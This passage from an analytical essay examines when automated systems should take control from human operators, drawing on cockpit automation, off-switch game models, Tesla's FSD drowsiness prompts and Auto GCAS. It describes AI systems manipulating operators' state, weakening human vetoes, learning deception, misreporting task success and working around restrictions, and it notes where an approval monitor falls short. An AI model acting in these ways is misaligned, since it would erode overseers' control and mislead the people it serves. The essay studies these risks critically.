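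Inagaki and Sheridan reply that formal authority is a poor reason to blame someone who had no time to use it. Keeping the pilot nominally in charge for the last second before V1 does not enable the pilot to decide well in that second, but it gives investigators somebody to blame, which may be convenient for the system's designers.

Responsibility can instead fall on those who chose the rule. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes a set of rules, from a group effort led by Miller, under which the people who design, develop and deploy a computer system share moral responsibility for it. These rules don't settle every case. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. Sharing responsibility among many people can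 also leave each of them with very little.

A takeover rule fixed in advance makes the question easier to answer because it leaves a record. Someone decided that a missed danger was five times as bad as a needless intervention, someone supplied the error rates, and a regulator approved the result. Investigators can examine each of those decisions after an accident. To be fair to pilots, though, whoever takes away their authority for those seconds must also accept that the pilots are not to blame for what the machine does.

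## What changes when the system that reads the operator also gains control?

Inagaki's rule for late engine failures uses the alarm, the aircraft's speed and V1, so the automation gains authority whether or not the pilot is stressed. A state-based trigger instead gives it authority based on an estimate of the pilot's condition. In the design Feigh and colleagues described, the same software measures the operator, interprets the measurement and reassigns the tasks, so the system that may take over a task also judges whether the operator is fit to keep it.

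When the system that assesses the operator also gains control, other people will find its assessment hard to check, even if it is unbiased. Nobody has an independent measure of overload to compare with the software's estimate. The operator can object, but an estimate of overload casts doubt on the operator's judgment. Once the automation has the task, nobody finds out whether the operator would have coped, so a needless takeover can look the same as a necessary one.

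### Fixed code and learned systems

A fixed program that engages the autopilot when a workload estimate passes 80 gains nothing by taking control, but whoever chose that threshold might. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits over missed emergencies but not over needless takeovers has a reason to choose 60 instead, and the program will then apply that choice on every flight.

A learned system may contain no such number for investigators to examine. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. Whether it learns to favour takeovers depends on what the reward measures. A reward for time in control favours them directly. A reward for task success can also favour them, because software that does the task better than a tired person gets a higher reward by taking over. The designers may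 intend this, provided that the reward also accounts for what the person loses in a takeover.

Designers can also reward a system for leaving control with the person. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained software to help people with simulated cockpit tasks. Its reward included separate penalties for automating a task and for leaving the person idle, plus a bonus for not automating. The drone-landing tutor in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) gets its highest reward when an advanced learner shows low workload with the assistance off. Another part of its reward gives less credit for assistance as the learner improves.

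A penalty for taking over can keep a learned system from favouring takeovers, but only if the penalty is large enough. If the software loses 1 point for automating a task but doing so improves the task score by 3, it still scores higher by taking over.

### A threshold that favours takeover

The simplest way for a reading to favour the system is through a low threshold. Suppose that missing an overload costs 100 units and a needless takeover costs 20. If p is the probability that the operator is overloaded, a takeover is worthwhile when

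p × 100 > (1 − p) × 20

which means when p is above about 17%. Now suppose that the maker bears the full cost of a missed overload but only a tenth of the cost of a needless takeover, because pilots and airlines bear the rest. From the maker's point of view the 20 becomes 2, and the threshold falls to about 2%. If operators are overloaded 5% of the time, such a system would take over before its sensors had detected anything, and would hand back only on good evidence that the operator was coping.

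A learned system could reach the same threshold without anyone choosing it if its reward left out the operator's annoyance and loss of practice. It could also get there if it lacked feedback on which takeovers were unnecessary and counted every one that ended safely as a success. Its false alarms would then count as successes too, and further training would encourage more of them.

The system can be biased even if its sensors are accurate, because the bias is in how much evidence it requires before it acts. An auditor who tested only the detector's accuracy would miss this bias.

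### Making the operator look overloaded

Automation also affects the workload it measures. It may control how many alarms sound at once, how fast new tasks arrive, and which tasks stay with the person. An air traffic controller who gets the three most difficult aircraft will show more strain than one who gets the three easiest, and the software could then take over in response to that strain.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a related effect on how readily a person takes control back. It defines "override propensity" as the probability that a person exercises an override. In a simplified version of its rule, the person should override when the expected saving from human control exceeds the switching cost divided by this propensity. If the switching cost is 2 units, an alert operator with a propensity of 0.8 should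 override when the expected saving exceeds 2.5 units, while a tired or very trusting operator with a propensity of 0.2 should do so only when it exceeds 10.

Banik and Hovakimyan point out that designers can change an operator's propensity to intervene through alerts, workload management and the operator's trust. They intend this to help people intervene at the right moments, and their model gives the person and the automation the same objective. But the same measures could make people intervene less. Their method can also estimate the propensity from an operator's past interventions, and a system that aimed to keep control could use that estimate to check whether it was reducing interventions. So far they have tested the switching rule on a simulated drone holding its height, and they leave it to future work to check the propensity against real operators.

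The effect can occur without an incentive. Liang and colleagues found that workload rose at first when people worked with their robot assistant, and they attributed this to the effort of learning how it intervened. They add that people who don't realise that control has shifted may tense opposing muscles against the assistant. Since the software read heart signals and arm movements, one takeover could in principle produce the signs that set off the next. Performance-based triggers could have a similar effect, because people in the noise experiment reported anxiety with them.

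There is no sign of such a spiral in the robot study. In the two harder jobs, people with the state trigger rated their adverse feelings lower than either other group did.

### Treating resistance as impairment

A pilot who cancels an automated takeover may be coping well or may be too confused to see the need for help. The software has to interpret the refusal, and its interpretation depends on the data it was trained on.

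Suppose an alarm has a 32% chance of being true, like those of the detector that was right nine times out of ten. If coping pilots refuse 80% of takeovers and overloaded pilots refuse 40%, a refusal lowers the probability of overload to 19%, and the system should back off. If coping pilots refuse 30% and overloaded pilots 60%, the same refusal raises the probability to nearly half. To find out which rates are right, researchers would need to know which of the refusing pilots really were overloaded.

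Disagreement can also be mistaken for stress, because someone fighting the automation for the controls is likely to have a fast pulse, a tight grip and an angry face. In the robot study, frustration could help to start a takeover, so annoying the operator could make the assistant more likely to step in again. This hardly matters with a robot arm and a block, and operators could stop the assistance anyway. But if every objection raises a pilot's stress reading, each one counts as further evidence that the pilot shouldn't have control.

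The captain at Ypsilanti braked after V1 because the nose would not rise. Software with no information about the jammed tail would have correctly recorded that the captain was under extreme stress and had seriously breached procedure.

### Tracing the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for such incentives in a design before anyone builds it. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and link the software's decision, the things it may affect, and its reward. They proved that a design can give the software an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. For a system whose reward depends on having control, one path is:

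alarms, pace and task allocation → operator's state → estimated state → who has control → reward

The software's actions can affect the operator's state, which in turn affects the software's reward, so the software may be able to get more reward by changing that state. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. Because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, the system might get more clicks by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions.

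The method separates two incentives that a state-based trigger tends to combine. Software has a "response incentive" if its best strategy depends on the operator's state, and an "instrumental control incentive" if it can gain by influencing that state. An adaptive system must respond to the operator's state for the measurement to be useful, but it doesn't need to gain from changing that state. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that an agent should have no incentive to control, and an operator's alertness seems a natural candidate.

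A path on the diagram doesn't show which way the software would push the operator's state. If the reward includes task success, another path runs from the operator's state to the operator's performance and on to the reward, which gives the software a reason to keep the operator fresh. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that drawing one requires knowing what causes what. Their definition also leaves out side effects, such as when a badly designed alarm flusters a pilot even though the software gains nothing from it.

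### When a helpful machine stops deferring

A machine may override people even if control is not itself one of its goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human, but which is unsure what the human wants. The robot can immediately take an action that may help or harm, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the robot is switched off.

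If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting without it. Waiting is better when the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, because the human's decision then provides new information. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose that the action is to take over the controls, and that this is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

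- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- waiting for a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- waiting for a human who errs at rate e: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth 5 when the human errs 10% of the time, so the machine defers, but only 1.5 when the human errs 45% of the time, so the machine overrides. It switches from deferring to overriding at an error rate of 40%. In a state-based system, the machine itself estimates the error rate, so its reading of the human's stress can be enough to make it take over. This can happen when nothing about the aircraft has changed, and the takeover is still wrong four times in ten.

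In this example, the machine defers to the human as long as the human is less likely to be wrong. Its estimate of its own reliability therefore matters as much as its estimate of the human's.

| Probability that the takeover is right | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time | Human error rate above which the machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
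| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

An overconfident machine would override a competent pilot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn designers against overconfidence, but they add that a machine with too little confidence is of little use.

The machine should also allow for errors in its reading of the pilot. Suppose that overloaded pilots err 45% of the time and coping pilots 10%, and that only 32% of overload alarms are true. The average error rate after an alarm is then 0.32 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.10, or about 21%, and waiting is worth about 3.9, so the machine should still defer. With these figures, an alarm would have to be true about 86% of the time to justify overriding the pilot. A system that treated every alarm as certain would override far too often.

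Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Everyone knows before the journey, without a sensor, that a toddler can't judge the car's driving. A trained pilot, however, is normally competent, and the only evidence to the contrary may be an estimate from the machine that is about to take over.

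### What later versions of the game add

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Emergencies may reverse this, since an overloaded pilot might choose the right radio frequency and then brake at the wrong moment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other patterns of human error and other robot beliefs. It confirmed the main result that a robot has less reason to let itself be switched off when it is sure what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that a robot paired with an imperfectly rational human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

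Uncertainty helps only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant things. The paper also found that a robot with a perfect model does better than one that always obeys, which is a fair argument for giving machines some authority. But no designer has a perfect model of a pilot, and leaving out things the pilot cares about would tend to make the software too ready to overrule.

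The original game also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. "The Off-Switch Game" notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. Body sensors give a takeover system such a source, since it can use them to estimate the pilot's condition without asking.

It may be better for a machine to act without asking even a fully rational human if the machine has information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer is running an older or a newer operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the expected payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if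 the assistant runs code for the older system without asking and asks only about code for the newer system, because that code can crash the computer.

Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less, so an airline can't assume that a better cockpit display will make the software more deferential. The better arrangement in their example does benefit the human on average, so less deference isn't always a loss. In a cockpit, though, the pilot may be unable to tell a well-founded intervention from a bad one.

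Asking also has a drawback, as Rouse pointed out in 1988. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for overseeing, and assumes each side has private information. In the takeover example, waiting for a pilot who errs 10% of the time is worth 3 more than acting at once. If the penalty for interrupting the pilot is greater than 3, a helpful machine will act without asking.

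The model's most important assumption for takeovers is that the human and the machine share a payoff. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the model to many steps, instead makes how readily the machine asks depend on the rewards it has learned. Suppose the machine in the example also earns a private bonus whenever it has control. A pilot who errs 10% of the time would allow 58% of takeovers, so by waiting the machine gives up 42% of the bonus on average. Once the bonus exceeds about 7, the machine does better to act at once, without any reading of stress.

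Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a benevolent machine can gain from weakening a human veto if its goal is "settled", meaning that it treats the goal as fixed and doesn't expect an override to correct its mistakes. A goal of protecting people rules out harming them, but not arranging matters so that they never use their veto. In a cockpit, for example, the pilot might still have an override button but be too busy, or too trusting, to press it. Clark concedes that whether real systems have settled goals is disputed, and that the argument establishes "an incentive, not a prediction". For a machine that is uncertain of its goal, deferring can be the better choice, as in the original game.

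### Have trained systems influenced the people who judge them?

The clearest experimental evidence comes from language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. When a booking failed, the chatbot learned to claim it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users would reward this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

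That selectivity is the closest parallel to a system that reads its operator, because the model used signs of vulnerability to choose how to treat a user. But another language model played the users, and the researchers designed situations that rewarded manipulation. The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary products.

Evidence from 2026 is closer to everyday use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses on public policy when researchers explicitly steered the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they did not. Appeals to fear were among the most frequent cues, and body sensors can detect fear, though a cue in a response doesn't prove that it affected the reader. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that the agent severely misrepresented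 its success to the user in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Case studies by the AI company Anthropic include models steering a human coworker against a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes its model Claude working around restrictions on real websites and in its own tools, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

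No study has shown an adaptive automation system manipulating its operator's state, or its reading of that state, to gain control. Nearly all the systems in the experiments on body signals and performance used fixed switching rules, so they couldn't learn to do this. Singh and colleagues came closest to the conditions in which it could happen. Their software used task data and body signals such as heart rate and breathing. They trained it on recordings from nine people, then tested it with 19 others. One version stopped learning after training, and another kept learning during each person's session. A third system followed fixed rules and stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded.

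| Result | Fixed rules | Learned, then fixed | Kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload rating, out of 100 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Effort rating, out of 100 | 65.5 | 57.7 | 74.5 |
| Tracking error, in pixels | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| "The AI works reliably", out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

People reported the most workload with the version that kept learning, yet after the session they rated it the most reliable. The software is unlikely to have learned to tire people out and win their trust, because its reward penalised automation and included nothing for gaining authority, and it had less than an hour with each person. In an analysis of a version trained on the same kinds of data, body signals accounted for only about a quarter of the information the software used. Singh and colleagues suggest that people had to work harder to follow a system that kept changing. During the sessions,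 people also gave higher trust ratings to the version that had stopped learning.

Singh and colleagues didn't test for steering, so their results can't rule it out either. A direct test would train two systems that were identical except that only one was rewarded for having control. If the rewarded system's operators received more alarms or harder tasks shortly before takeovers, and showed more strain as a result, that would be the first real evidence of the problem.

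## What happens when the system recommends its own takeover?

In September 2025, Tesla owners began to see the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" when their cars detected signs of sleepiness. FSD is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The driver still had to switch it on, so the message belongs at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer recommends one option and a person decides. But the same car both assessed the driver's alertness and recommended its own driving system.

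### The Tesla messages

Tesla had warned sleepy drivers since 2023. *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* (Morris, 2023) described the original feature as a sound and a touchscreen notice, which drivers could disable. Software version 2025.32.3 added the recommendation to use FSD. On 11 September 2025, a hacker who follows Tesla's software posted the wording, which CleanTechnica (2025) reproduced along with a second message: "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." Both messages seem to appear when someone is driving manually and the cabin camera or lane sensors detect a problem. Wired then reported on the messages, and Futurism's summary of that report called them an advertisement for FSD.

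The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) objected. Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Tesla and asked for a response by 30 September 2025. She wrote that promoting FSD to a drowsy driver contradicts Tesla's manuals and what the company had told the agency, and that the feature "recommends engagement when the driver may not be capable of continuous supervision".

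The manuals give different advice. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* requires "a fully attentive driver". Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning* shows an alert that reads "Take a break" and suggests the driver consider stopping to rest. This warning works only above 65 km/h, after at least 10 minutes of driving, and with self-driving off. A driver who follows the FSD message therefore also switches off the drowsiness warning. FSD has its own driver monitoring, but Tesla concedes in the manual that this monitoring may fail to alert an inattentive driver.

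It is unclear which message a sleepy driver sees in late 2026. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, from September 2026, says Tesla's cars display the FSD message, while the manual gives "Take a break". The two messages may apply to different software versions or countries.

The congressman was Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, who wrote to the US transportation secretary that month. In the letter, described in his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he treats the two messages differently. He calls it "one thing" to suggest FSD to an alert driver who drifts for a moment, because that driver can still supervise it, but a driver whom the car has found to be drowsy may not be able to.

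The letter also cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. In late November, Fadilpasic (2026) was still reporting dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*. The videos are good evidence that people sleep while the car drives, but poor evidence about the message's effect, because they don't show whether the drivers had seen it or would have fallen asleep anyway.

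NHTSA's open investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas with FSD concerns fog, glare and dust, not drowsiness. Drowsiness comes up once, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks Tesla to explain a social-media post with the slogan "A computer can never get sleepy therefore a computer must make all driving decisions" and whether the post implies more automation than the cars have. A computer never gets sleepy, but it can still fail to see through fog, so the slogan's conclusion doesn't follow. The same letter asks how Tesla keeps drivers ready to step in when visibility is poor, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer.

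### From recommending to acting

That September, Tesla also introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, which can act without the driver's agreement. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), it can turn FSD on during manual driving if the car detects that the driver is not attentive enough, "for example, reaching toward the back seat". FSD then continues driving.

Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) describes a second trigger, an imminent collision that automatic braking may not prevent. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator has no effect, and pressing the brake slows the car but doesn't cancel the manoeuvre. The driver can cancel it only by steering hard against it. When Tesla announced the feature, it had not said whether drivers could turn it off or how often the system would intervene by mistake.

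The collision trigger resembles Inagaki's case for machine authority, since it depends on an outside event and leaves no time to ask the driver. The attention trigger depends on the system's assessment of the driver and raises the same problem as the drowsiness message. Once the danger has passed, the car is driving under the supervision of somebody it has just classified as inattentive.

### Is a sleepy driver safer with FSD?

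The argument for the message is that software doesn't get tired. Many sleepy drivers won't stop when a screen tells them to, so without FSD they would probably keep steering while half asleep. Teslarati's *Tesla hacker finds lifesaving FSD suggestions in 2025.32.3* similarly argues that the messages could greatly reduce driving by exhausted or distracted people.

Tesla's statistics don't settle whether that is right. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared for European regulators, reports that FSD is at least as safe as manual driving. Its fleet-wide comparisons separate crashes by road type, period, and whether FSD or a person was driving, but not by whether the driver was sleepy or alert. A letter published by Senator Markey's office quotes a much stronger claim, reportedly by Tesla's finance chief, that a car using FSD is "10x safer" than one driven by a human. Even if that were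 true on average, the average would include many alert people correcting the software's mistakes.

The objection to the message recommending Full Self-Driving (FSD) is that FSD relies on the alertness the driver has lost. Using it may also reduce the driver's remaining alertness, because watching without driving can cause passive fatigue.

Whether FSD is safer for drowsy drivers depends on how often they correct the dangerous situations the software gets into, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 drowsy people each drive for another hour. If they drive by hand, 10 crash. If they use FSD, the software gets into 20 dangerous situations that only the driver can correct. If the drivers correct 60% of them, there are 8 crashes, and FSD is a little safer than driving by hand. But if watching makes the drivers sleepier and they correct only 40%, there are 12 crashes, and FSD is worse. At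 50%, both ways of driving lead to 10 crashes.

The message can also change how many people stop:

- "Take a break" persuades 300 drivers to stop, and the other 700 steer for themselves: 700 × 10 / 1,000 = 7 crashes
- the FSD message leaves only 100 willing to stop, and the other 900 use FSD: 900 × 8 / 1,000 = 7.2 crashes

In this example, FSD is safer for everyone who keeps driving, but recommending it still causes slightly more crashes because it keeps 200 extra people on the road. If FSD's rate were 5 crashes per 1,000 instead of 8, recommending it would lead to clearly fewer crashes. A fair test of the message therefore has to count the drivers who would otherwise have pulled over, whom a comparison of FSD with manual driving leaves out.

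### How a recommendation can settle the decision

A driver who reads "Stay focused with FSD" is free to ignore it, but the message still heavily influences the decision, partly through its wording. It presents FSD as a way to stay focused, whereas the manual requires drivers to be focused when they use FSD. "You seem drowsy. FSD is safe only if you stay alert" would describe the same situation but would probably lead fewer people to turn FSD on.

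The word "detected" also presents an estimate as a fact. Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, so a truthful message would say that the driver might be drowsy. A driver who feels fine and reads "Drowsiness detected" has to decide whether to trust the car or themselves. Sleepy people are known to be bad judges of how sleepy they are.

The message also doesn't mention stopping, which is the safest choice but takes the most effort. Turning on FSD takes one press of a button on the steering wheel, while resting means finding an exit, parking, and arriving late. Tired people tend to choose the easy option, so a message that mentions only that option encourages a choice they were already inclined to make.

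The recommendation also arrives when the driver is least able to weigh it, and they must read it while driving at speed. The same driver could compare the options properly when asked in the driveway what the car should suggest if they became drowsy.

A system can also repeat itself. If a driver has a 20% chance of accepting each time, and each answer is independent of the last, the chance of accepting at least once in five messages is

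1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If a driver refuses four times and accepts once, the car ends up in control, because a refusal lasts only until the next message, while FSD stays on until someone turns it off. This asymmetry remains even though real answers are not independent. After repeated messages, some people would become more stubborn and others would give in to stop the noise.

Tesla has a financial interest in recommending FSD, which costs $99 a month according to a Tesla post quoted in NHTSA's letter. Electrek argues that if a car responds to a dozing driver by suggesting FSD rather than by pulling over, its monitoring is designed "around keeping the feature on". But engineers who believed that FSD would save lives may equally have written the message. The driver can't tell which motive was behind it, and the effect on the driver is the same.

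### An offer, a recommendation and a veto

The default, or what happens if the person does nothing, often influences the decision most. A neutral offer would list the options, including rest, without favouring any. The forced choice in the noise experiment was neutral in this sense. A recommendation favours one option. A "takeover unless vetoed" makes takeover the default, so the system takes control after a few seconds unless the person objects.

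Suppose 40 of 100 drowsy drivers are too sleepy or too busy to respond to any message in time. Of the 60 who can respond, 30 would accept a neutral offer of FSD and 42 would accept a recommendation. If the system takes over unless the driver vetoes it, the 18 who would have rejected the recommendation cancel the takeover.

| Design | What happens to a driver who doesn't respond | Takeovers per 100 drivers |
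|---|---|---|
| Neutral offer | Keeps driving | 30 |
| Recommendation | Keeps driving | 42 |
| Takeover unless vetoed | The car drives | 82 |

With these figures, persuasive wording changes 12 outcomes and changing the default changes another 40, all for people who made no decision. Saying that "82% of drivers accepted" under the third design would be seriously misleading, but a log that recorded only cancellations would give that impression.

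The third design may not be the worst, because a takeover could save the life of a driver who is unconscious and can't respond. But the automation must be able to cope alone, for instance by stopping the car safely, since a driver who doesn't respond may also be unable to supervise it.

### Do people under pressure follow a machine's advice?

The classic demonstration is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no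 visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the door they knew.

This experiment put people under something like real stress. But everyone heard the alarm, so it can't show whether they would have been more sceptical without it. Some may also have assumed, sensibly, that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in all. In a simulation, participants briefly saw images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. The task was hard and the imagined stakes were high, but the participants were not in danger, and no calmer group did the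 same task for comparison.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025) reports a milder effect among experts, in a study that varied time pressure directly. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

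So stressed people don't always obey machines. The pathologists had their own expertise to weigh against the advice and could see what they were judging. The people in the smoke had neither advantage, and a driver told that they are drowsy is in some ways closer to them. No machine in these three experiments recommended that it take over the task. The experiment in which army aviators received suggestions to automate a task came closer, but it measured their performance and understanding, so it doesn't show how often they would have refused a bad suggestion.

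### What a system that can argue might add

Unlike a six-word message, a language model can reply to objections, and several large experiments have tested how well such models persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human.

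In a much larger experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, as reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Personalisation added comparatively little, so a system may gain little persuasive power from knowing its operator's heart rate. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is more worrying for anyone taking advice in a hurry.

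*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counted the manipulative cues in a model's responses and measured changes in what roughly 10,000 participants believed and did. The model could change both, but using more manipulative cues did not reliably make it more effective. A company that checked its assistant's messages for appeals to fear could therefore miss messages that influenced people.

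These participants all sat at a screen with time to read, and none was operating anything. Stress might make people easier to persuade, or it might leave them unable to follow an argument. Some cars already have assistants that can hold a conversation. The September 2026 release notes list tasks for Tesla's assistant, Grok, such as making phone calls and adjusting the climate control, but don't mention recommending FSD.

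### When approval becomes routine

Software developers have more practice than drivers at approving what a machine proposes. AI coding agents, which write and run programs, often need the user's permission to change a file or run a command. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests and stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue".

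The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many requests if 93% of them were harmless. To find out how carefully people check, an experimenter would have to include requests that should be refused and count how many were approved. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is reasonable if they notice the trouble in time.

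Anthropic's first remedy was to have its agent ask for permission less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes confining the agent to a "sandbox", a part of the computer where it can do little damage, so it needs no permission for most of what it does there. In the company's own use, this cut requests by 84%, and those that remain are more likely to deserve attention.

Auto mode gives many of the approvals to a second AI model. In Anthropic's tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. That miss rate is high for a safeguard, but the sample is small, and the fair comparison is with a tired person who approves nearly everything.

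The second model sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the second model toward approval. The drowsy driver, by contrast, gets a message from the Tesla that contains almost nothing except reasons for the car to take over.

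## Can a fixed trigger replace a judgement about the person?

Tesla's drowsiness message depends on the car's estimate of the driver's condition. Many other takeover systems, including Inagaki's rule for late engine failures, make no such estimate. They respond to an event outside the operator, an unanswered prompt, or the time since an accident began.

### The last moment before the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make the pilot pass out, and a pilot in cloud can lose track of which way is up. The US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012). Earlier systems sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to.

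The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the recovery itself. Its software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, so the pilot feels about five times their normal weight.

A simplified calculation shows why the software has to predict a path instead of using a fixed height. Take a fighter flying at 250 metres a second that needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright before it pulls up. Gravity uses up about 1 g of the pull, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path into an arc with a radius of

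250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 metres

The height it loses before it levels out is then

1.5 × 250 × sin(dive angle) + 1,600 × (1 − cos(dive angle))

In a 30-degree dive, the aircraft needs about 400 metres of height to recover, so the recovery must begin 3.2 seconds before it would hit the ground. In a 60-degree dive, it needs about 1,125 metres, and the recovery must begin 5.2 seconds before impact. A rule that started the recovery at 500 metres would act slightly early in the first dive and fatally late in the second.

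Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. The F-16 was less than four seconds from impact when it rolled upright and climbed.

Auto GCAS does not need to detect the pilot's condition because it acts only at the last moment, by which point nearly every capable pilot has already pulled up. A trigger that acted 20 seconds before impact would interrupt many capable pilots in the middle of an attack run, so it would need some way to tell them from unconscious ones.

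### Why rescue comes third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which includes staying within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons delivery or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

A rescue system can have good reason to put rescue last. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, point out that pilots can switch the system off. A pilot would probably do so if it kept interrupting attack runs, and then it could not save anyone.

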